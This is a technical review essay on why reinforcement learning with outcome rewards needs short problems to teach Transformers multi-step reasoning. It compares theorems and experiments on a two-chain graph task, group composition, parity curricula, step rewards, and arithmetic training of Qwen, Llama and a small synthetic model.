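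Ran-Milo and colleagues choose $\beta_0$ first and then $m$. They make $\beta_0$ negative enough that a walk restricted to its own chain almost certainly takes more than the chosen number of steps. The walk still reaches the end eventually, because the first vertex's only neighbor is forward, so with high probability it finishes within some much larger number of steps. They then make $m$ large enough that the model is unlikely to leave the chain within that time. The result holds for any chosen number of steps, any distribution of starting positions and a reward as close to 1 as desired. It needs chains of at least three vertices, since with two the start is always the first vertex and its only neighbor is the answer.

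In the example, $\beta_0=-3$ gives a walk of about 18,000 steps on average, as it did in the five-room corridor. With $m=20$, the model has about a 99.8% chance of reaching the end without a stray step. With $m=10$, it would almost certainly take a stray step first. Direct traversal needs only three steps, so it is as reliable as the walk with $m=20$ when its forward score is 12 and every other score is zero. A longer walk needs larger scores for the same reliability.

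The model for which they prove what training learns has less freedom. Its value matrix is fixed, with $x=y=1$ for every edge, so an edge raises the scores of both its endpoints. The current vertex would then score at least as high as its forward neighbor, and the model could get stuck on it. The set-up therefore prevents the model from repeating the current vertex, and also from generating edge tokens. Both procedures remain possible:

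| Procedure | $a$ (leaving edge) | $b$ (entering edge) | $x$ (source) | $y$ (target) | Forward score | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, free values | $n$ | $0$ | $0$ | $n^\xi$ | $n^{\xi+1}$ | $0$ |
| Long walk, free values | $-m$ | $m-\beta_0$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $m$ | $m-\beta_0$ |
| Direct, fixed values | $m$ | $0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $m$ | $0$ |
| Long walk, fixed values | $m$ | $m-\beta_0$ | $1$ | $1$ | $m$ | $m-\beta_0$ |

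With fixed values, the two procedures differ only in how strongly the model attends to the edge entering the current vertex. In direct traversal, the model ignores that edge, while in the long walk it attends to it more than to the edge leaving the vertex. Training can adjust both attention entries, so it could in principle reach either procedure.

### Efficiency depends on the model

Direct traversal is efficient for a one-layer model that treats all vertices alike. Such a model processes each edge separately, so it cannot combine $(2,9)$ and $(9,4)$ to find that 4 is two places after 2. From vertex 2, it gives vertex 4 the same score as vertex 8, which is at the same position in the other chain. A jump beyond the neighboring positions is therefore as likely to land on the wrong chain as on the right one. The model also gives both ends the same score unless the start is next to the end,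 so a one-step answer is right at most half the time. A step-by-step traversal may be needlessly slow for a deeper network, which can combine edges before it outputs a token, as in the look-ahead of Ma and Sojoudi.

The number of steps also depends on how much each step can hold. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies models that reason with continuous thoughts. Such a model takes its whole output vector as its next input instead of sampling a token, so one step can hold several vertices at once.

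Their task uses general directed graphs, which can branch. The model gets the edges, a root and two candidate vertices, exactly one of which is reachable from the root. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer in which every vertex has its own vector. The thought after $c$ steps is the sum of the vectors for all vertices reachable from the root within $c$ steps, rescaled to length 1. For example, if edges lead from root 1 to vertices 2 and 3, the first thought is $(e_1+e_2+e_3)/\sqrt3$, where $e_i$ is the vector for vertex $i$. In the first layer, each edge collects the vectors of its source and target. In the second, the current thought attends to all edges whose source it already contains and adds their targets. A final operation removes weak signals and gives the remaining vertices equal weight. The model then answers with the candidate that is more strongly present in the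 thought. It needs as many steps as the diameter of the graph, here the largest distance between two connected vertices. The dimension of the vectors grows with the size of the vocabulary, so each step carries much more information than a single token.

For Transformers of constant depth that write ordinary tokens, the best upper bound on the number of steps that Zhu and colleagues knew of was proportional to $n^2$, where $n$ is now the total number of vertices. A binary tree with ten levels of branching has 2,047 vertices, and continuous thoughts cover it in ten steps. A walk that searches this tree one vertex at a time and backs up after every dead end makes at most 4,092 moves, because it crosses each edge at most twice. That is far fewer than $n^2$, which is about 4.2 million for this tree. Nobody had proved a lower bound for ordinary tokens, and Zhu and colleagues leave that to future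 work.

Continuous thoughts of this kind save steps by following several branches at once, so they would save none on the two-chain task, where each vertex has at most one successor. The set of reachable vertices grows by one per step, and a search from position $k$ reaches the end of the chain after $n-k$ steps, as in direct traversal.

Zhu and colleagues also trained such models on problems whose solutions take three or four steps. The models learned to imitate worked solutions in stages, predicting the next vertex after one continuous thought, then after two, and so on. A two-layer model with continuous thoughts solved nearly all the problems. With ordinary tokens, a two-layer model solved about 75% and a 12-layer model 83%, while guessing would give 50%.

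The two-layer model's attention roughly matched the construction. At the first step, the average attention score was 2.12 for edges from reachable vertices and 0.04 for edges from unreachable ones. The worked solutions showed only one path, but the thoughts also represented vertices on other branches. The weight was higher on the most recently reached vertices and highest on those along the path to the answer. In a variant, the training target at each stage was a random vertex at the right distance from the root, whether or not it led to the answer. That model was also nearly perfect and searched in much the same way.

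## Why training needs short problems

Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that gradient flow learns direct traversal on the two-chain task if a constant share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end of their chain. They call this share the simplicity mass at that distance. They also prove that if every problem starts far from the end, training barely changes the model.

### When every start is far from the end

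Let $a$ be a fraction between 0 and 1, and suppose that every training problem starts more than $an$ steps from the end of its chain. With $a=1/2$ and chains of 100 vertices, every problem needs more than 50 steps. The theorem then guarantees

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_{\text{roll}}(\theta(t)),\,p_{\text{roll}}(\theta(0))\big)<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } t<\varepsilon^2e^{\kappa n}.$$

Here $p_{\text{roll}}(\theta(t))$ is the distribution of rollouts after training for time $t$. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give the same event. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the probability of any set of rollouts changes by at most one percentage point. The constant $\kappa$ depends on $a$, on the model's initial preference for forward over backward steps and on its initial chance of switching chains, but not on $n$. If $\kappa$ were 0.1,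 adding 100 vertices to each chain would make the period of guaranteed near-zero change 22,000 times longer. The bound holds for test problems of every length, so the model barely improves on short problems either.

Training stalls because errors compound. Suppose that each step carries a 20% risk of an error that turns the final answer into a coin flip. (The proof treats long jumps this way. A long jump lands on either chain, more than one position ahead of or behind the current one, and both ends are equally likely after it.) A straight walk of $D$ steps then earns $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot0.8^{D}$ on average:

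| Steps | Expected reward | Gain if the risk falls from 20% to 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.554 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 0.500007 | 0.000006 |

A walk with detours takes more steps and receives even less reward. On the 50-step problem, direct traversal, a long walk and random guessing therefore all receive a reward of about one half, which leaves almost no training signal to favor one over another. The theorem assumes exact gradients. With sampled rollouts, reducing the random error in the average reward to 0.000007 would take about five billion of them.

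The proof applies the same reasoning to the gradient. Only walks without long jumps can earn more reward on average than guessing by coin flip. Such a walk gets at most one vertex closer to the end per step, so it needs at least $an$ steps. If each step has probability at least $q$ of being a long jump, a walk avoids them all with probability at most $(1-q)^{an}$, which shrinks exponentially with $n$.

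A small change in the weights might still change the probability of a jump sharply. Ran-Milo and colleagues rule this out with a bound on the derivative of $h$, the probability of at least one long jump:

$$|\partial_\theta h|\le\sqrt{h(1-h)}\,\sqrt{n/\zeta},$$

where $\zeta$ is the minimum initial lead of forward over backward steps. Since $1-h$ is exponentially small, so is the derivative.

The last part of the proof shows that the model cannot drift slowly to a place with a larger gradient. The jump probability changes by no more than the total change in the attention entries. As long as the entries have barely moved, jumps remain likely, the gradient stays tiny, and the entries keep barely moving. (The written proof uses a lower bound on the jump probability that shrinks as $1/n$, which is too weak for an exponential rate. The assumption of a constant chance of switching chains gives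 a strong enough bound, because all but at most three vertices of the other chain are a long jump away.)

Some training distributions meet the conditions of neither theorem. If starting positions are uniform, the theorem about stalled training does not apply because some problems are short, and the theorem about learning direct traversal does not apply because it also excludes problems at intermediate distances from the end. The models in the paper's experiments still learn from such mixtures. Another example is training in which every problem starts $\sqrt n$ steps from the end. The calculation above suggests that this would still be too far, because $0.8^{\sqrt n}$ shrinks faster than any power of $n$. At a distance of $\ln n$, the signal would shrink only as $n^{-0.22}$, which is slow enough for training in polynomial time.

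How short a problem must be also depends on the model's reliability. With a 1% risk per step, a straight walk of 50 steps earns 0.80, almost as much as the two-step walk earned with a 20% risk. As the risk falls, long problems can even become more useful than short ones. At a risk of 20%, a small reduction in risk raises the reward on a two-step problem about 1,800 times as much as on a 50-step problem. At a risk of 2%, it raises the reward on the 50-step problem more than nine times as much as on the two-step problem. Short problems are therefore most important early in training, before the model can complete a long walk.

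### Group composition

A similar barrier appears in a task studied by Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, first titled *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, here an outcome reward. The model gets a starting state $y_0$ and $L$ operations $g_1,\dots,g_L$, and has to find the final state:

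$$y_\ell=g_\ell(y_{\ell-1}),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

The number of operations $L$ is the horizon, the number of reasoning steps that the problem needs.

For example, a state could be an arrangement of seven cards, and an operation could be a reshuffle that amounts to an even number of swaps. There are 2,520 such reshuffles, and each produces a different result from the same starting arrangement. The model writes down the arrangement after each reshuffle and gets a reward of 1 if the final arrangement is correct.

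The operations form a finite non-commutative group with $d$ elements, so their order generally matters. There are also $d$ states. Huang and colleagues also assume that using the listed operations in a wrong order, or repeating some of them, almost never leads to the correct final state. A reward is therefore good evidence that the model followed the intended sequence, unless it guessed the answer.

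A frozen network module takes a state and one operation and produces the next state almost without error. Training adjusts only the attention matrix, which has to find the right operation for each step. Every operation has a label, and a fixed but unknown rule pairs these labels with the positions where the model writes its answers. At the start of training, the model attends equally to all $L$ operations, so the module receives a blend of them.

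The module can cope with this blend only if there are few operations. If the right operation gets a share $A$ of the attention, the right next state gets a weight of about $d^{\,CA}$ before normalization, where $C$ is a constant that measures how sharply the module responds. Each state that none of the listed operations leads to gets a weight of about 1. Take the card example with $C=4$:

- With two operations, $A=1/2$ and the right next state has a weight of about 6.4 million. The wrong operation has the same weight, and all other states together have only about 2,500. The model therefore picks the right operation half the time and solves a quarter of the problems.
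- With ten operations, $A=1/10$ and the weight is only 23. The right next state gets a probability of 0.8%, and the chance of ten right steps in a row is about 2 in $10^{21}$. Nearly all the reward comes from guessing the final state, which succeeds once in 2,520 attempts.

Huang and colleagues prove that a Transformer trained with outcome reward alone learns the composition for any horizon from 2 to $C$, in a number of updates polynomial in $d$. Its attention then concentrates on the right operation at every step. For horizons above $2C$, the initial reward is about $1/d$, and while the attention scores stay close to zero, every entry of the gradient is at most of order $d^{-\Omega(L)}$, where $\Omega(L)$ grows at least in proportion to $L$. The theorems do not cover horizons between $C$ and $2C$.

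Imitation training avoids this barrier because it scores each step separately, given the correct previous state. Even when the right state has a probability of only 0.8%, the loss on that step gives a usable gradient, regardless of whether the other nine steps succeed. Huang and colleagues prove that imitation works in polynomial time for horizons up to any fixed power of $\log d$. But imitation requires worked solutions, which already show the model which procedure to use.

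### Steady progress and long plateaus

Training with outcome reward can overcome the barrier when the problems have a mixture of horizons. Huang and colleagues start with a horizon of $C$, which the model can learn directly, and multiply it repeatedly by a ratio $R$ until they reach the maximum. They draw each training problem's horizon at random from this list. Although there is no schedule, the model learns the shorter horizons before the longer ones, which they call an implicit curriculum.

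The gradient from problems with horizon $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$\Delta_L^{\,L}\,(1-\Delta_L),$$

where $\Delta_L$ is the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated state. If $\Delta_L$ is well below 1, the power $L$ makes the gradient tiny. If $\Delta_L$ is almost 1, the model has nearly mastered the horizon, and the second factor makes the gradient tiny. Steady progress requires the next horizon to start contributing before the current one stops.

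Whether this happens depends on how attention spreads over the operations. A longer problem lists more operations, so the right one needs a larger score to get the same share of attention. In the card example, the model gets a step right about 99% of the time once the right operation has 40% of the attention. When the scores are large enough to reach 40% on eight-step problems, the right operation in four-step problems gets 61%, and the model makes an error on those problems about once in 71,000 steps. If the next horizon after 4 is 64 instead of 8, the scores must grow until the right operation in four-step problems gets 93% of the attention and the model makes an error on them once in two billion steps. The four-step problems have to provide most of that growth, but by then their gradient is about 28,000 times weaker than in the eight-step case.

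For their theorems, Huang and colleagues call a horizon visible when its expected reward reaches 0.01 and mastered when it reaches 0.99. If $R$ grows with $d$, the wait between mastering one horizon and seeing the next is proportional to $d^{\,C-1}$, apart from factors that also appear in the case of constant $R$. For a constant ratio of at least 2, the wait is at most proportional to

$$d^{\,CR/(C+R)-1}.$$

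With $C=4$, the exponent is 3 for very large ratios, but only $1/3$ for $R=2$, $1$ for $R=4$ and $5/3$ for $R=8$. Once a horizon is visible, the model masters it quickly in both cases. Large gaps therefore lead to long plateaus with sudden jumps, which Huang and colleagues compare to grokking, the delayed and abrupt generalization seen in supervised learning. The plateaus are still only polynomially long, so in theory a mixture with large gaps is far better than long problems alone.

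In small-scale experiments by Huang and colleagues, a one-layer model composed operations from a group with 96 elements. When trained on problems of only one length, it learned to solve those with 5 operations almost perfectly but made little progress on those with 15 or 45. When trained on a mixture of all three lengths, it progressed from each length to the next. With a mixture of 5 and 35, the reward on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout training. Unlike the theory, the experiments used a commutative group, in which operations give the same result in any order. For five operations, 120 orders earn the reward instead of one, which makes the shortest problems easier to learn than in the theory. Huang and colleagues consider this effect mild at the lengths they tested.

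### Multiplication with language models

Huang and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply pairs of $N$-digit numbers, with a reward for the exact product. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and ran it for 1,000 updates. When all training problems had the same number of digits, success depended on the model:

- Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers. Trained on five-digit numbers, it stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates.
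- Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion parameters, learned from four-digit, five-digit and six-digit numbers. Its skill carried over to numbers with three to nine digits.

The five-digit problems were therefore too long for the smaller model but not for the larger one. What counts as "short" depends on the model, just as it depends on the risk per step in the two-chain calculation.

Each model was trained on mixtures with smaller or larger gaps between problem lengths. The smaller model trained either on every length from three to nine digits or only on three, six and nine digits. The larger model trained on either four, six and ten digits or four, ten and eighteen. With the smaller gaps, accuracy rose in steps, first on easy problems and then on harder ones, and the models reached nontrivial accuracy on the longest training problems. With the larger gaps, accuracy on the next length plateaued for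 a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

The comparison of gap sizes is cleaner for the smaller model, because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. For the larger model, the mixture with larger gaps also ends with much harder problems, so the failure at eighteen digits could be due to their difficulty rather than the gap. The ratio between neighboring lengths doesn't predict the outcome by itself. A mixture that goes from six to nine digits (a ratio of 1.5) failed on the smaller model, while one that goes from six to ten (a ratio of 1.67) worked on the larger model. The training also penalized overlong responses, so we can't tell from these runs whether outcome reward alone favors short solutions.

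### How the two theories fit together

In both theories, a long rollout earns little reward because many uncertain steps have to go right in a row, but the theories differ in what makes a problem short. Every two-chain prompt lists both complete chains, whether the start is two steps from the end or fifty. A forward step therefore competes with the same number of alternatives, and what the model learns from two-step problems applies fully to longer ones. In group composition, a shorter problem has a shorter prompt with fewer operations competing for attention, so the skill carries over only partly to longer problems. This would explain why the two-chain theorem doesn't require problems of intermediate length, while large gaps in length cause plateaus in group composition.

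Huang and colleagues describe the two-chain result as closely related work that gives asymptotic guarantees for a fixed set of data conditions. They say their own analysis goes further by following realistic training dynamics throughout learning. It does use finite steps and predict when plateaus occur, but the current two-chain theorem also gives an explicit, polynomial training time, and both analyses use exact expected gradients.

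Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the group-composition paper as follow-up work that needs weaker assumptions about the mixture of difficulties. They object that its frozen module already performs each step perfectly, whereas their own model has no such module. But their value matrix is also frozen and already encodes the two endpoints of every edge, so both models mainly have to learn where to attend.

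Their other objection matters more for the question of efficiency. They describe group composition as a "single-chain" problem, whereas several algorithms can solve their own task. In group composition, the problem fixes the places where the model writes its states, so every rollout has exactly $L$ steps and training could not have chosen a longer procedure. The group-composition theorems therefore explain when outcome reward can teach multi-step reasoning, but they are not evidence that it favors efficient reasoning.

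### Curricula with partial answers

A trainer can also present problems in order of difficulty instead of mixing them. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes such curricula for a model that has to find a hidden path through a tree of choices. The main example is parity, where the model receives $d$ bits and must determine whether the number of ones at $k$ secret positions is odd. These positions are the same in every problem. The model picks positions one at a time and decides when to stop, while a frozen module updates a running result. At first, the model picks at random among the permitted positions.

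A wrong choice of position still gives the right answer half the time. The right first choice improves on this only if all later choices are right too, which happens with probability about $d^{-k}$. Detecting an advantage of size $g$ takes about $1/g^2$ samples, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of positions. Bu and colleagues prove that direct training with a single update needs at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples, while a curriculum with one update per stage needs at most about $(k+1)d^2$. For $d=8$ and $k=3$, these expressions give 16.8 million and 256, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In their experiment with these values, both curricula they tested converged after 76 samples and direct training after 1,600,076.

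One curriculum cuts off the chain of thought after one choice, then after two, and so on. The other provides the beginning of the correct solution as a hint and gradually shortens the hint. Both begin with few uncertain choices.

These curricula also provide more information than a reward for the final answer alone. When the trainer cuts off a chain after two choices, the checker compares the result with the correct parity of the first two secret positions, so the model effectively gets feedback on partial progress, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out. They also note that one update per stage is a simplified form of training. The lower bound for direct training likewise concerns a single large update, so it doesn't show how many samples a long series of small updates would need.

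Bu and colleagues present the two-chain result as an instance of their general principle that a curriculum saves exponentially many samples if each stage is only moderately hard for a model that has learned the previous one. The result fits this principle only loosely, because two-chain training uses one fixed mixture, has no stages and never checks partial answers. Parity also needs its stages for a different reason. Finding the first two secret positions does not reveal the third, so each stage teaches something new, whereas the same forward step works everywhere on the two chains.

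The benefit was much smaller when Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on three benchmarks. In Countdown, the model must find a calculation that reaches a target number. MATH contains mathematics problems, and Blocksworld requires planning how to stack blocks. The scores below are the percentage of problems for which at least one of $K$ attempts is right (pass@K), averaged over nine values of $K$ from 1 to 256.

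| Benchmark | Before training | No curriculum | Longer chains | Shorter hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 18.5 | 36.0 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| MATH | 16.5 | 36.3 | 38.2 | 33.8 |
| Blocksworld | 5.1 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Hints helped most on Countdown but did worse than training without a curriculum on MATH. On Blocksworld, lengthening the chains made almost no difference on average and lowered the success rate for a single attempt from 1.9% to 0.8%. Bu and colleagues conclude that the best curriculum depends on the structure of the task. The theorem's exponential savings require that the model have an extremely small chance of finding a full solution and that the stages break the solution into manageable parts. A real benchmark may not meet these conditions.

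### Rewards for every step

Rewarding each step can make long problems learnable without short ones. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this for parity and for the logical functions AND and OR. With eight relevant bits, the model combines them into four intermediate results, then two, then one. It can earn a reward for each of these seven results. The checker judges each result using the earlier results the model wrote, so the model is rewarded for a correct combination even if the inputs were wrong.

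Lyu and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer can learn all the steps in a single update that uses only the sign of each entry of the exact gradient. The update has to be large. With 50 candidate bits, increasing the step size from 1 to 5 raises the attention on each of the two relevant bits from 12% to 49.9% in the first round of parity. The model also starts with an attention mask that limits each round to the previous round's results, so it doesn't have to learn that part of the procedure.

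A reward for only the final answer produces a gradient with hardly any information about which bits matter. Lyu and colleagues consider all $2^d$ parity functions on $d$ bits and show that the variance of the gradient across these functions is at most $M/2^d$, where $M$ bounds how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. With 50 bits there are about $10^{15}$ functions, and their gradients are so similar that sampling noise easily hides the differences. The bound is much weaker if the candidates are limited to parities of two of the 50 bits, because there are only 1,225 of them. A final reward is therefore also more informative for parity when the solution is short.

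Whether a model learns all steps at once or one after another depends on the feedback, not on whether the method is reinforcement learning or imitation. Imitation training that supplies the correct previous steps also teaches all steps at once. If the model has to continue from its own earlier steps while the target solution stays fixed, it learns one round per update, because the targets for later rounds make sense only once the earlier rounds are right. Lyu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can become sequential in the same way if its step rewards use such fixed targets.

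Step rewards also require someone to decide which steps count as correct. Rewarding every forward step on the two chains would teach direct traversal even from distant starting points, but the preference for the short procedure would then be part of the objective.

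## Experiments with small Transformers, Qwen and Llama

The theorems on the two-chain task cover a one-layer model trained with exact gradients, frozen values and a slight initial preference for forward steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also ran experiments without these conditions, using one-layer models on the same task and language models on arithmetic problems. The results are strong evidence that training needs short problems, but weaker evidence that training itself favors efficient procedures.

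### One-layer models on two chains

In the one-layer experiments, the attention and value matrices both start from random numbers of about $10^{-8}$, so the model initially gives nearly equal scores to all next tokens and has no preference for forward over backward steps. REINFORCE trains both matrices on sampled rollouts, with the batch's average reward as the baseline and Adam as the optimizer. Each run makes 6,000 updates, with 50,000 problems per update.

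With starting vertices drawn evenly from all positions except the last, the trained models scored as follows:

| Chain length $n$ | Correct answers | Direct traversals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

At $n=12$, about 5% of the rollouts reached the right end by some other route. These routes need not be slower, since a rollout that skips a vertex on the right chain saves a step but does not count as a direct traversal.

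In another run with $n=12$, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained only on problems that start one to four steps from the end. The model then solved every test problem by direct traversal, including those that start 11 steps away. It did better than the model trained on all distances, probably because long problems contribute mostly noise while a model is still unreliable.

A third set of runs varied the share of short problems. The chains had five vertices, and training problems started at one of the first $k$ vertices, with $k$ between 1 and 4. All test problems started at the first vertex, four steps from the end. All training problems also started there when $k=1$, but only a quarter did when $k=4$. Test accuracy was still higher when training included more short problems. Chains of five vertices are too short to check whether the training time without short problems grows exponentially with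 $n$, as the theory predicts.

### Greedy decoding and the token limit

The models sampled their steps during training, but Ran-Milo and colleagues tested them with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token and can therefore hide inefficiency. A model that steps forward with probability 55% and backward with probability 45% would produce only direct traversals under greedy decoding. If it sampled its steps, it would take about 66 steps on average to get from the first vertex of a 12-vertex chain to the last, instead of 11. The trained models may have favored forward steps much more strongly than this, but the percentages in the table would be the same if they hadn't.

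Greedy decoding also makes long successful walks nearly impossible to observe. In the theory's model, the next step depends only on the current vertex. With greedy decoding, such a model makes the same choice every time it returns to a vertex, so a rollout that visits a vertex twice goes round in a loop forever. A model that prefers backward steps would therefore appear to fail, even if it would eventually reach the right end when sampling. (In the experiments, training also adjusts the values of vertex tokens, so earlier steps can have some influence on the next one.)

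The tests also limit rollouts, to $n+1$ new tokens for the runs in the table. From the first vertex of a 12-vertex chain, this leaves room for one backward step and one forward step to make up for it. A slow but reliable walk would usually count as a failure.

A limit during training would matter more, because the objective would then favor short walks. Ran-Milo and colleagues report the limit for evaluation but give none for training, though some limit seems likely in practice. For $n=12$ the vocabulary has 600 tokens, and a model that chose uniformly among them would need 300 tokens on average to hit one of the two chain ends. With a limit of 13 tokens, it would hit one only about 4% of the time.

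These runs show that models can learn direct traversal even when the theorem's simplifying assumptions don't hold, though a token limit may have helped.

### Equations modulo 2

The language-model experiments use Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, two openly available models with about three billion parameters each. A problem consists of equations in random order, and every variable is 0 or 1. A small example is:

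$$\begin{aligned}
x_2&=(x_4+1)\bmod 2, & x_5&=(x_1+x_2)\bmod 2, & x_3&=1,\\
x_1&=(x_3+1)\bmod 2, & x_4&=(x_1+x_3)\bmod 2. &&
\end{aligned}$$

The task is to find $x_2$. Starting from $x_3=1$, one gets $x_1=0$, then $x_4=1$ and finally $x_2=0$. The equation for $x_5$ is irrelevant. The depth of a problem is the number of equations on the longest path from a given value to the target, so this problem has depth three. The problems in the experiments have 15 variables and a depth of up to 14.

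Ran-Milo and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, sampling eight solutions per problem. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the response used the required tags. Training took 800 updates of 64 problems each, or about 51,000 problems.

All test problems had depth 14. Since the answer is 0 or 1, guessing is right half the time. After training on depth-14 problems alone, Qwen scored 52.9% and Llama 50.2%. With 1,000 test problems, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so neither score is clearly above chance. After training on an even mixture of depths from 1 to 14, Qwen scored 96.2% and Llama 99.3%. The mixture contained about 3,700 problems of depth 14, one fourteenth as many as the depth-14 training set.

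Compounding errors are a plausible explanation, as on the two chains. With a 20% risk of error per step, the expected reward is 0.90 on a one-step problem but only 0.52 on a 14-step problem, where careful reasoning earns hardly more than a guess.

The model still receives plenty of rewards in this case, but they carry little information. If the model guesses, a group of eight solutions contains both right and wrong answers more than 99% of the time, so GRPO makes a substantial update that mostly reinforces whichever guesses happened to be right. In Huang and colleagues' multiplication runs, by contrast, a guess is very unlikely to be right, and problems that were too hard gave almost no reward.

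A mixture of depths is also more varied than a single depth, but the number of depths cannot explain the mixture's benefit. Ran-Milo and colleagues compared two mixtures of three depths each, both with a third of the problems at depth 14. Test accuracy was 96.8% with depths 4, 9 and 14, but only 52.9% with depths 12, 13 and 14.

### When short problems are not enough

In the two-chain theory, short problems are sufficient as well as necessary, because the same forward step works at any length. One Llama run fits this prediction, since the model still scored 98.6% at depth 14 after training on depths 1 to 9.

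Very short problems alone were not enough for Qwen, however. An earlier version of the paper by Ran-Milo and colleagues used a similar task with ordinary integers, in which each equation adds a constant to one other variable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on three ranges of problems and tested it on problems that need 14 steps:

| Steps in training problems | Correct answers | Responses in the required format |
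|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| 1 to 9 | 80.6% | 89.4% |
| 1 to 4 | 1.2% | 7.3% |

All three models solved more than 98% of the problems in their own training range, but the model trained on at most four steps failed on almost all long problems. On most of these, it did not give its answer in the required form, which suggests that its solutions went wrong before they reached an answer.

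This contradicts what the theory would predict if it applied directly to language models. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks may require training problems of some minimum difficulty. One possible reason is that the one-layer model can apply the same weights at every step and ignore its earlier steps, whereas a language model has to keep track of a growing solution, find the right equation in a longer list and retain the ability to finish it. Four-step problems give it little practice at this.

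### A model with a known history

Public language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know which reasoning skills they had before reinforcement learning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoid this by training a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. The model is about a thirtieth the size of the Qwen and Llama models above.

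A generator draws a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges are the dependencies between them. It then turns the graph into a word problem about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. A problem's difficulty is the number of operations in its graph. The model first learns by imitation from 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations and their worked solutions. GRPO then trains it further on about 200,000 problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

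Zhang and colleagues mainly report pass@128 (success in at least one of 128 attempts). An attempt counts only if the final answer and every necessary intermediate quantity are correct, so a lucky guess does not count. The metric does not measure efficiency, because extra steps do not affect the score.

On problems with at most 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a single attempt but not pass@128. The model became more reliable on problems that it could already solve occasionally. On harder problems, the result depended on the difficulty of the training problems:

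- Training on 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on test problems in that range and also on problems with 15 to 20 operations.
- Training on problems from the pre-training range brought little growth in reward.
- Training on 17 to 20 operations also stalled, even though the hardest test problems came from nearly the same range.

Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's edge of competence. It contains problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves when given many attempts. They recommend choosing training problems from this range and choosing again as the model improves, so that the problems get harder.

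This agrees with the group-composition theory, where a problem contributes little to the gradient if the model almost always fails it or has nearly mastered it. It also qualifies the advice to include short problems. Two-operation problems would probably help little if the model can already solve 10-operation problems, while an 11-operation problem is short enough for it to learn from.

A small amount of pre-training data from a new setting can determine whether reinforcement learning succeeds there. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting and added a few two-operation problems from another. When the added problems made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, reinforcement learning on both settings did not transfer the skill to the second. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems with up to 20 operations there too. In theoretical terms, the model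 needed some initial chance of taking a correct step before rewards could make that step more likely.

More imitation training can also supply this initial skill. Zhang and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation in different ways between imitation and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Mostly imitation with a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy on problems in that range. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, a small share of imitation followed by much more reinforcement learning worked better.

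They also tested rewards for correct intermediate steps. Combining these with the reward for the final answer raised single-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5% and reduced structural errors in the solutions. The model more often reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning when it was rewarded for the answer alone.

### Short problems for the synthetic model

Ran-Milo and colleagues used the same 100-million-parameter model and training method to test whether easier problems help. They trained the model for 200 updates on one of two mixtures, each split equally among four difficulty levels, and then tested it on 197 problems with 20 operations. Training on problems with 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations gave a pass@128 of 80.2% (158 problems solved), while training on problems with 17, 18, 19 and 20 operations gave 48.2% (95 solved).

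This fits the finding about the edge of competence, because only the first mixture includes problems at or just beyond the limit of pre-training. The "simple" problems in this comparison need 10 or 13 operations, far more than the short problems in the two-chain experiments.

The scores are a weak measure of how reliable the model became. If all test problems were equally hard, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt would be enough for a pass@128 of about 48%, and 1.3% would be enough for 80%. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Ran-Milo and colleagues checked only each attempt's final answer. When answers are small whole numbers, 128 attempts give a model many chances to reach the right one through faulty reasoning. The difference between the two mixtures is still large, but some of the problems may have been solved by luck.

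These runs also cannot show that reinforcement learning discovered an efficient procedure, because the model had already learned from worked solutions that demonstrate one. Ran-Milo and colleagues therefore looked for evidence of efficiency in the public language models' solutions.

### Are the learned solutions efficient?

They asked GPT-5.1, a language model from OpenAI, whether each of 100 correct solutions traced the dependencies back from the target to a given value and then computed forward along the same path. The earlier version of the paper reports that all 100 did.

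This is evidence of systematic reasoning, but only indirect evidence of efficiency. The instructions to GPT-5.1 did not mention length, repeated calculations or irrelevant variables, so a solution that followed the procedure and then repeated every calculation could still have passed. The sample also excluded wrong answers, so it does not show how often the model started a long or confused solution and failed.

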